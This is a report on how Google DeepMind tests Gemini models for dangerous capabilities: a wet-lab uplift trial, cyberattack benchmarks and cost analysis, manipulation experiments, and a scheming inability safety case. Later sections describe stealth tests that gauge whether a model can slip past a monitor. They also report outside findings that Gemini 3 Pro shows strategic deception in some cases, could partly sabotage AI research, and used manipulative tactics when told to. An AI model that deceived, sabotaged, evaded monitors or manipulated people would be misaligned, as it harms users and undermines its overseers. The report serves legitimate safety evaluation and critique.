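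Over 39 four-hour sessions, the volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was the share of volunteers who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

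| Measure | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, so the trial found no sign that AI helped on its main measure. The AI group did better in the cell-growing task and finished it about six days earlier, but the difference in success rates was statistically significant only among volunteers who attended at least 35 sessions.

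The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis devised after the trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one.

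The volunteers' experience helps explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and supplies wrong in the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The AI group became less confident in its assistants during the trial, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

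Superforecasters and experts had expected AI to help much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the trial. They predicted a completion rate for the core tasks of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. This suggests that expert judgment, like exam scores, can mislead, and Google DeepMind relies on experts to estimate how much its models would help an attacker.

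The trial has limited relevance to any particular Gemini model. Volunteers could switch between companies' models, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held volunteers back. Real attackers would have to find their own supplies and laboratory, which the trial provided, but they could take longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

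The Frontier Model Forum had one seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, and the researchers consulted funders on parts of the design. That gave the AI industry a small role in a study of its own products. But the researchers registered the main measure before the trial began, so nobody could replace it unnoticed after seeing the results.

### Expert judgment or fixed cut-offs

Google DeepMind describes its CBRN verdict as a "holistic, expert-led decision." It calls model evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm," especially where tacit knowledge matters, and the trial supports this caution. Models that could beat virologists on written questions gave beginners only modest help in the laboratory, so a company that treated a high exam score as proof of danger would probably have raised a false alarm. A fixed score threshold could also miss a real danger if a model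 with mediocre overall results excelled at the one step where attackers usually fail.

The company also says that it builds in a safety margin. If staff cannot rule out that a model has reached the CCL, they label it "cannot rule out" and apply safeguards as a precaution. This rule is cautious, but how cautious depends on how much evidence staff require before they rule something out.

Critics object that outsiders cannot check that. The GovAI staff member's review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on "internal judgment with limited external accountability." A threshold fixed in advance would commit the company before it knew the results or was close to a launch. Without one, Google was able to describe Gemini 3 Pro's information as "occasionally actionable" and, three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro's as "highly accurate and actionable,"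 yet place both models below the same alert threshold. Both findings may be correct, but readers could not have predicted the second from the published evidence.

More detailed reporting from Google DeepMind would help. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares seven developers, rated Google DeepMind's CBRN reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. Anthropic's tests included a trial of how much its model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. But Anthropic also had to use judgment, and said it was adding stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

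The laboratory trial also shows how hard it is to choose a good threshold in advance. Suppose a company had promised to act if 20 percent of beginners with AI completed the core tasks. That would have seemed sensible given the forecasts, but the tasks were so hard that the AI group would have stayed well below 20 percent even if AI had doubled the success rate. Comparing beginners with and without AI would avoid this problem, but measuring the difference reliably would take a much larger trial.

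Google DeepMind could instead fix the procedure in advance and leave room for judgment about the result. Before testing a model, it could record which scenarios it will use, how it will choose the experts, and how large an increase in an attacker's chance of success would count as an alert. It could give the sensitive parts of this plan to a government institute, publish the rest, and later explain any departure from it. The company already asked experts to estimate this kind of increase when it tested Deep Think, so the main change would be to set the alert threshold before seeing their answers.

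## Testing for cyberattack capability

Testers can have a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, whereas they can't safely have it try out a chemical weapon. The usual format is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a hidden piece of text (the flag) that it can reach only by completing the task. It is harder to tell how much the ability to capture a flag would help a criminal. Google DeepMind tries to measure this by estimating how much a model would reduce the financial cost of the most damaging kinds of attack.

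### What an attack costs

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argued that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack. They proposed tracking this with a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians track inflation by pricing a basket of typical goods. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose seven kinds of attack, from phishing to attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about.

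To find out which phases of an attack cost the most, the researchers studied 13 of the most damaging attacks since 2010, including the WannaCry ransomware and the breach of the credit agency Equifax. Ten security experts at Google estimated the days of work and direct expenses a Google specialist of median skill, working without AI, would need to repeat each of the seven phases. A second expert checked or commented on every case. The researchers priced labor at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10 percent of the total cost.

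| Phase | Average share of the cost | Cases in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious software | 36% | 9 of 13 |
| Scouting the target | 19% | 7 |
| Doing the damage | 18% | 5 |
| Exploiting a flaw | 10% | 4 |
| Delivering the software | 8% | 4 |
| Controlling it remotely | 6% | 3 |
| Installing it | 3% | 2 |

Thirteen cases make for fragile averages. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raised the average cost of doing the damage from $16,500 to $525,000.

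Suppose stealing an airline's customer records costs $200,000, a figure invented for illustration like the others here. The thieves spend $120,000 on building the software, $40,000 on scouting the airline, and $8,000 on each of the other five phases. Delivering the software to the airline is one of those five, so a model that made delivery free would save them only 4 percent. A model that cut the cost of building the software by 90 percent would save $108,000 and reduce the total to $92,000.

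The bottleneck has now moved to scouting, which was 20 percent of the original cost but is 43 percent of the new one. The next model to get better at scouting will therefore make more difference than it would have before. Staff have to recalculate the costs as models improve, and can't treat any skill as permanently harmless.

Few criminals earn $500,000, but a lower salary would reduce the labor cost of every phase by the same proportion, so each phase's share would change little. A more serious weakness is that pricing the work assumes someone is available to sell it. A gang that knows nobody who can write the software would gain far more from a model that writes it than the savings suggest. Cost per attack also leaves out the number of attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues thought that the AI of early 2025 would mainly help attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and a gang that pays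 half as much per attack can afford twice as many.

### The "key skills" benchmark

Google DeepMind used this analysis to decide what to test. Pattern Labs, an outside security firm, supplied 50 unpublished challenges. Two were trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard, meaning difficult even for experienced practitioners. Google DeepMind calls the set its "key skills" benchmark. It covers reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack.

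The first model with published results, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of the 50 challenges and only one of the hard ones. It could issue 30 commands per challenge. Small errors in the commands often ruined a long sequence, and the model tended to fall back on generic strategies or keep trying slight variations of an idea that had failed. It did best at staying hidden, succeeding 40 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues took this as a warning that the field was paying too much attention to exploitation and too little to evasion. They also offered another explanation, that the evasion tasks depended less on getting a long series of commands exactly right.

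At first, the company used the new benchmark alongside older tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the AI Agent Index lists both these challenges and the hacking tests from the 2024 research. By the time of Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind had retired the other cyber tests that appeared in its earlier model cards, because they added "little signal" to the key skills results. It makes sense to drop tests that add little information, but as a result no single series of scores runs from Gemini 1.0 to the present.

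The company also expected the 50 challenges, which it now calls v1, to become too easy for models. Most of the tasks that matter in v1 are single steps, such as writing a program to exploit a known flaw. With the same outside firm, the company built a harder set, v2, in which each challenge simulates a whole attack and the model has to complete several stages in a row. The v2 set covers all seven kinds of attack in Rodriguez and colleagues' basket.

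### From a score to a verdict

Google DeepMind has not published the score at which a model reaches the cyber CCL. Its security experts review the results and decide, treating the scores as evidence of how much the model would cut an attacker's costs on average. Rodriguez and colleagues had proposed a "cost differential score" to express this reduction as a single number. The main results for Gemini 3 Pro are counts of solved challenges, so readers can see the score and the decision but can't check how the experts got from one to the other.

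That step is difficult because the CCL is about helping people, while a capture-the-flag score measures what a model does alone. If each v2 challenge had five stages and a model passed each stage half the time, it would complete a whole attack in about 3 percent of attempts. The company allows between 10 and 200 attempts at a challenge and counts one success as a solution. Even with only 10 attempts at each, this model would have a 2 percent chance of failing all 13 challenges. Gemini 3 Pro failed all 13, so most of them probably had at least one stage that it passed much less than half the time.

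But a criminal doesn't need the model to do everything. If Gemini 3 Pro could manage four stages out of five, a gang that could do the fifth itself might save most of the cost of the attack. The model could therefore score zero and still provide substantial uplift. The v1 challenges are useful here because they test the skills separately, and Gemini 3 Pro did very well on them. The experts had to weigh its high score on separate skills against its zero on complete attacks, and the company has not explained how much each counted.

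The calculation also includes the cost of running the model. If each attempt costs $100 in computing and the model needs 75 attempts, the total is $7,500, almost as much as the thieves in the airline example spend on one of the cheap phases. This is why Google accounted for computing costs when it compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think. However, a conclusion that depends on a model being expensive to run will not hold for long if computing keeps getting cheaper.

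### The scores so far

| Model | v1 hard challenges (12) | v2 end-to-end challenges (13) | End-to-end scenarios reported in October 2026 (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental | 1 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 models | 6 | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11 | 0 | |
| "Previous generation" | | | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | | | 12 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to cross the cyber alert threshold, in June 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think followed. That November, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, nearly twice as many as before. It solved two of them using shortcuts that the designers had not intended. Experts read the transcripts, concluded that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both to be cautious.

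Gemini 3 Pro had solved almost all of the v1 challenges. Google DeepMind relied on the v2 result, which it described as preliminary, to confirm that the model was still below the CCL. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also between the alert threshold and the CCL, but Google gave no challenge counts on the model card, so outsiders can't tell whether the new model had solved any of the 13 v2 challenges.

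Gemini 4 Argon later solved all 12 simulated end-to-end scenarios, according to Dragan and Popa, while the previous generation had solved five.

The two results, 0 out of 13 and 12 out of 12 eleven months later, cover different numbers of challenges, so they may not be directly comparable. The 12 scenarios are clearly not v1's 12 hard challenges, which test individual tasks and 11 of which Gemini 3 Pro had already solved. They are much more like v2, since both simulate whole attacks. Google may have dropped one of the 13 challenges, in which case the five successes would come from a later Gemini 3 model or better elicitation. Or it may have built a new set, some of it easier than v2.

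The rise from five to 12 is therefore the only safe comparison between the generations. It is large and consistent with the direction of the earlier scores. Google could resolve the remaining uncertainty by publishing Gemini 3 Pro's score on the 12 scenarios. A score of zero would mean that the two sets are about equally hard and that the longer trend holds.

If Google kept its rule that one success is enough, Argon's perfect score also doesn't show how reliably it can complete each attack. It might succeed in nine attempts out of ten or in one out of a hundred. That difference may not matter to an attacker who can practice in private, but on a live network, repeated failures could alert the defenders. Because Argon already has the maximum score, the test can't show whether a later model is more capable. Two weeks after the Argon results, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a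 newer model as Google's strongest, with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity," but Carbon could at best tie with Argon on these 12 scenarios.

### Google's own exam

Google commissioned, ran and marked the tests that produced all of these scores. Popa, who signed the announcement of Argon's results, is also the second author of the paper that set out the method. Dafoe and Flynn, two of the framework's public signatories, co-wrote the paper too.

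Some of the usual worries about a company grading its own models don't apply here. An outside firm helped write the questions, and a model either captures the flag or doesn't, which leaves less room for generous grading than an essay on virology would. Google also has a reason to want high scores, not just low ones, because it sells Gemini to people who defend networks. It publicized a score of 12 out of 12, which a company trying to look safe would have had reason to play down.

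The objection is stronger against the verdict. Google decides when a set of challenges has stopped being informative and how hard to make the next one. In November 2025, a model that had nearly finished the first set stayed below the CCL partly because it could not do the second. Google had good reason to build the second set, which was more realistic, but a developer that can keep writing harder tests can always find one that its model fails. To rule this out, Google would have to say before testing which result on the new set would mean that a model had reached the CCL.

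Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro with tasks they designed around situations in which a model might help a real attacker. They found it faster than people at some well-defined work, such as using standard tools and basic reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), but it had more trouble with hard tasks. Google DeepMind said its cybersecurity team had found this consistent with the internal results. The trouble with hard tasks fits the zero on v2 better than the 11 out of 12 on v1, though the testers may have meant something different by "hard", which can't be checked without their names or scores. For Argon, Google DeepMind again included independent external cyber tests in its safety report.

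When Google released Argon to selected cyber defenders, Kovacs reported that the company said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Finding a flaw in real software is better evidence of skill than capturing a flag on a practice machine. But it is only part of an attack, and one discovery doesn't show how often the model searched and found nothing.

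### What independent testers have measured

Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and names the models in its published results. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated multi-step attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's end-to-end simulations.

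AISI does not appear to have published a comparable cyber result for any Gemini 4 model, so a hospital or bank currently has no public government score for comparing Gemini 4 with its rivals on the same simulated attack. Officials may well know more than the public does, because AISI tested Gemini 2.5 and the American government had early access to Argon.

The institute's work on other models makes Google's results more believable. AISI measures a "time horizon," the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months at 80 percent reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the horizon would grow about fivefold in the eleven months between Google's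 reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Argon. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI did not yet know whether they were exceptions or the start of a new trend.

A jump from five scenarios to 12 in one generation is plausible, since models from two other companies made large gains on tests that Google had no part in, but those gains can't confirm Argon's particular score. A single AISI test wouldn't settle the matter for long either. The institute's researchers told Help Net Security that the latest models were beginning to exceed the limits of its cyber tests, a problem Google also has.

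## Testing for harmful manipulation

To test Gemini for harmful manipulation, Google DeepMind has it try to influence real people. Volunteers discuss a political issue, an investment or a health product with the model, and researchers measure whether the volunteers change their minds and act accordingly. The experiments show fairly clearly that Gemini can influence people within one conversation. They are much weaker evidence about the risk the framework covers, which is that someone could use a model to change beliefs and behavior in ways that lead to severe harm.

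### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

The tests build on *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Google researchers and outside academics. It distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons. Manipulation exploits people's biases or misrepresents information in a way that makes them less able to decide for themselves. This process is harmful in itself. Both manipulation and rational persuasion can also have harmful outcomes, such as financial loss or injury.

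Suppose a chatbot persuades a retiree to move her savings into a new fund. If it falsely tells her that the offer closes tonight, the process harms her even if the fund doubles in value. If it gives her accurate figures and the fund then collapses, only the outcome harms her.

El-Sayed and colleagues wanted developers to pay more attention to the process. They argued that people broadly agree manipulation is wrong, while the effect of advice depends on who receives it. Counting calories may help one person but harm another who is already underweight. Developers can also find manipulative tactics in a model's replies more easily than they can trace distant consequences. Since manipulation leaves people less able to choose well, reducing it should also prevent many bad outcomes.

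The framework nevertheless counts only outcomes, which Google DeepMind attributes to its "capability-focused nature." A policy on severe risk does need to separate catastrophes from lesser wrongs, since a model could trick a million people into buying slightly worse headphones without causing a disaster. The European Union's AI Act similarly bans manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

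### How the experiments work

The company's largest published study tested Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. Each country had separate experiments on public policy, finance and health.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read a set of cards that favored one side. The others chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had instructions to push them toward one side. For about half of these people, the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as guilt, fear or false urgency. For the rest, they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Everyone then rated their view again.

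The cards are the baseline without generative AI. Because they were also one-sided, the study measures how much more persuasive a chatbot is than written arguments, not the chatbot's total effect.

The researchers also let participants act on their views. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition on a subject such as police use of facial recognition, or give up part of a bonus of about $3 to support a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they could stake a small bonus on their chosen investment strategy, and in the health experiments they could trade some of their bonus for a trial of a dietary supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictional. Tricking people into serious losses would have been unethical, so the researchers used small stakes instead.

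### What Gemini 3 Pro could do

The table gives the share of participants who took each action. The figures for switching include only people who initially opposed the side that the cards or Gemini promoted.

| Result | Cards | Gemini, told not to deceive | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
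| Switched preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked their bonus on their strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios, in which 1 means no difference from the cards. When they told Gemini to manipulate, the odds ratio for switching was 2.10 in policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. The largest effect was among people who already leaned toward the fund that Gemini promoted, whose odds of coming to favor it much more strongly were 4.76 times as high as with the cards. That happened to 49 percent of them, compared with 17 percent of those who read the cards, so the rate was about three times as high.

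Gemini had less influence on what people did than on what they believed. The differences in donations and supplement trials were not statistically significant, though more people signed petitions and staked their bonuses after talking to Gemini.

The cards may explain some of the variation between topics. The health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from focus groups, changed more minds than the finance cards, so Gemini had a harder baseline to beat. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

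Telling Gemini to manipulate people made surprisingly little difference to what they believed or did. In the policy experiments, it used manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of its replies with those instructions and 8.8 percent without them. Yet across all three subject areas, the two versions differed significantly on only three of 12 measures of belief and behavior. This fits outside research that Akbulut and colleagues cite. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that an AI model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts it offered.

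The link that El-Sayed and colleagues expected between a bad process and a bad outcome has not appeared consistently. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while attacks on other groups and attempts to sow doubt about sources such as the news were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting.

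### The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind reported much thinner evidence when it released Gemini 3 Pro, four months before the larger study came out. The company had recruited 610 people in Britain through the online platform Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read cards. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the cards on most measures, but not significantly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the model was not close to the alert threshold.

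An experiment of this size could miss a real improvement between models. If an older model changes the minds of 50 percent of people on average and a newer one changes 60 percent, an experiment with 200 people per model has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Several small improvements in a row could go undetected. Comparing every model with the cards helps, because the cards don't improve, but the company has not published what result would trigger an alert.

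Gemini 3 Pro also used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without instructions to persuade. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective and said it would keep monitoring the behavior. The increase did not count toward the CCL, which concerns what a model can achieve.

Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, reported a more worrying result in February 2026. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked several companies' models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without a jailbreak, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models almost never complied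 on extreme topics.

Both findings could be right, because a broad set of prompts may include few direct requests to persuade someone. Kowal and colleagues measured Gemini's willingness to persuade, not its effect on anyone, and willingness alone cannot make a model reach the CCL. But a propagandist apparently needed no special skill to use whatever persuasive ability Gemini 3 Pro had. That ability could be considerable. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experiments, including one by Schoenegger and colleagues (2026), in which AI models were more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to win.

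In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind devoted about 15 pages to manipulation, 12 to CBRN and seven to cyberattack. A year earlier, manipulation had taken up about three pages. Most of the 15 pages assess the model against the CCL, and the company also included outside tests. But the part on misuse safeguards has sections on cyberattack and CBRN and none on manipulation, the area in which Kowal and colleagues had found so few refusals from Gemini 3 Pro.

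### From one conversation to large-scale harm

Google DeepMind calls the manipulation CCL exploratory because research on severe risks from manipulation is at an early stage. For now, it focuses on the high-stakes areas where its experts consider severe harm most likely. Its cybersecurity staff can study the damage from past attacks, but nobody has a comparable record of disasters in which chatbots manipulated large numbers of people.

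The experiments can help estimate only one of the numbers needed to assess such a risk, the share of people who change their minds after talking to a manipulative chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs right after the conversation and paid people to take part, so their results can't show how long the effect lasts or how many people would choose to talk to such a chatbot. Suppose a political campaign gets a million voters to talk to one, and 10 percent change their minds. If a tenth of those still hold the new view on election day, the chatbot has changed 10,000 votes. If half still hold it, the figure is 50,000. If only 50,000 voters talk to the chatbot and a tenth of those persuaded still hold the new view, it is 500.

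Even the 10 percent could be too high, because people have little reason to defend their opinion of a fund they heard about minutes earlier, and the researchers counted a move from 49 to 51 on the scale as a switch. It could also be too low, since a real manipulator could have months to work on someone and could use personal information or a human-sounding voice. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a case that no ethical experiment could reproduce, in which a Belgian man died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him to end his life.

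Results also differed by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers pooled the experimental conditions for this analysis, so it doesn't show in which country Gemini had the greatest advantage over the cards. But the differences suggest that the 610 British participants were a narrow basis for judging a model that Google offers worldwide.

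In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) says the study provides the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring AI manipulation "in the real world," but also warns that its laboratory results do not necessarily predict real-world behavior, which describes the evidence more accurately. King says the company plans to study audio, video, images and models that can take actions, and is looking for ethical ways to test deeply held personal beliefs.

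### Does manipulation belong in the framework?

The case for including harmful manipulation rests mainly on cost and scale. A human con artist can work on only a few people at a time, while a model can hold thousands of conversations at once and adapt to each person. Kowal and colleagues warn that terrorist groups could use such models to radicalize vulnerable people, and that political actors could use them to target hundreds of thousands of social media users. El-Sayed and colleagues add that humans can't review so many conversations, which makes the abuse harder to notice. If Google DeepMind waited for a proven disaster before setting a threshold, it would have no early warning. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation, alongside CBRN and cyberattack.

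The objection is that nobody can say clearly when a model has reached the threshold. To reach the CCL, a model must change beliefs "systematically and substantially," but Google DeepMind gives no figure for either. The experiments also can't separate manipulation from good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their main measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts everyone who changed their mind, including people convinced by accurate facts. A model that was excellent at talking people out of conspiracy theories could score very high.

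Counting manipulative tactics instead would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as one. The AI model that the researchers used to label tactics was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on a set full of borderline ones. On a small sample of those harder cases, agreement between experts and the AI was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Experts and laypeople agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

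These objections are good reasons not to rely on the present threshold, but they do little to justify ending the tests. AI persuasion is cheap and has worked in experiments, and Google would have less reason to measure it if it dropped the domain. The harder problem is that an undefined threshold can make a model look safer than the evidence warrants, since the Gemini 3 Pro report lists "CCL not reached" in the same column for manipulation as for nuclear weapons.

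Google DeepMind could start with a harm that is easier to measure, such as investment fraud. It could compare a model with people using real scammers' scripts, check whether victims still believe the story a month later, and state beforehand what result would trigger an alert. Other researchers could adapt and repeat the test, since King says the company is releasing all the materials needed to run its human experiments. It could hardly release its questions about nerve agents in the same way.

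## Testing for automated AI research and loss of control

The remaining tests cover the framework's second group of risks, automated AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind has combined the two since version 3.1 because a model that does AI research has far more opportunity to act on hidden aims.

A misaligned model could do more harm if it writes training code and runs safety experiments than if it only answers everyday questions, because it could pass its aims on to its successors or hide flaws in them. The combined domain has two tiers, with the stealth and situational awareness TCL below the two AI research CCLs.

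Google DeepMind was already leaning toward this approach in November 2025, when it called its AI research tests a "more mature" way to manage misalignment risk than its stealth tests in its report on Gemini 3 Pro. But a model that is mediocre at AI research could still do great damage from inside Google's security systems, and only the lower tier would catch it.

### How well Gemini does AI research

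Google DeepMind's staff identified four main ways in which automated AI research could lead to harm:

- Malicious groups find it easier to develop dangerous AI.
- Developers come to depend on AI assistants that may be subtly sabotaging their work.
- A lead in automated research concentrates economic power or destabilizes relations between countries.
- Progress outruns the people and institutions that oversee it.

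Google DeepMind has one threshold for a model's ability to accelerate AI progress and another for its ability to fully automate a research team's work. It expects the two abilities to appear together, but either could increase some of these risks on its own.

The company measures progress toward both using RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning tasks that researchers at METR published in 2024. Each takes a human engineer several hours.

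| Task | What the model has to do | Used for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a training script run faster without changing what it does | Yes |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write fast code for a graphics chip | Yes |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model with scrambled internal data | Yes |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run | Yes |
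| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a language model without some standard mathematical operations | Yes |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a good chatbot | No |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Build software that helps an older model solve programming problems | No |

Google DeepMind left out the last two because they require internet access. For the others, it simulated a budget of 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Staff ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs, and took the best score in each sample. As in the cyber tests, this method favors a model that succeeds only occasionally.

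Staff made an exception for the scaling law task and averaged the scores, because the model can't see its score on that task and so couldn't pick out its best attempt. Much real research is more like this task than the others, because researchers often don't learn for months whether an idea was good.

Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the scaling law task and on speeding up the training script, and about the same on the other three tasks. On average, it slightly outscored the human reference solution, but Google DeepMind still placed it "substantially below" the alert threshold, which the company has not published.

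That verdict is plausible, since five short tasks with clear goals cover only a small part of a researcher's job. As with the hacking puzzles and biology questions, low scores are more informative than high ones, so the benchmark becomes less useful as models improve.

### Google's own progress as evidence

The company can also use the speed of its own research as evidence, which has the advantage of covering whole projects, including the meetings, failed ideas and waiting that RE-Bench leaves out.

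It is also hard to interpret. Suppose Google's models improve 50 percent faster in a year when the company also doubles its computing power and hires hundreds of researchers. To work out how much of the speedup came from AI assistance, staff would have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without it, and outsiders can't check that estimate.

In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. It said AI was automating some components of the research, but humans remained involved.

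Both findings can be true at once. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to writing and fixing code and 60 to choosing ideas, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project still takes 64 days. The team is about 1.6 times as fast overall, short of the doubling that version 2.0 of the framework required. Speeding up the coding further would hardly help. But if a later model also halved the other 60 days, the project would take 34 days, and the team would be almost three times as fast as at the start. A finding of "no significant acceleration" could therefore go out of date quickly.

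### The argument that Gemini could not cause severe harm

For misalignment, Google DeepMind has relied on an argument about what its models are unable to do. Phuong and colleagues published it in 2025 as a safety case for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company:

1. To cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans.
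2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Therefore, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm in this way.

Phuong and colleagues based the first premise on a comparison with employees. They argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those exceptions to succeed. They considered how a model might do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions.

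The second premise rests on tests. The argument is attractive because it does not require anyone to establish what the model is inclined to do, since even a model with terrible aims would be safe if it could not carry them out undetected.

The company's tests consist of 11 situational awareness challenges and four stealth challenges, though the Gemini 3 Pro report mentions five stealth challenges in one place. In the awareness challenges, the model must notice facts about its own setup that affect its task. In one of the stealth challenges, it works as a customer support agent under rules that slow it down, while a separate system occasionally checks whether it is following them.

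Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges. Overall, it did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models, though it clearly improved on two awareness challenges and scored much lower on one stealth challenge. Outside testers separately found that it was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but could not consistently carry out complex, multi-step sabotage.

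The outside testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances." Google DeepMind's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations. They relied on the inability argument, considering severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

### An outside review of the safety case

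*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough public criticism of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They first read the safety case separately and listed their concerns. They then checked its logic, worked out their own routes to severe harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three counter-cases. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counteract the bias of developers who assess their own work.

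They disputed the first premise by citing two accidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls without exceptional stealth.

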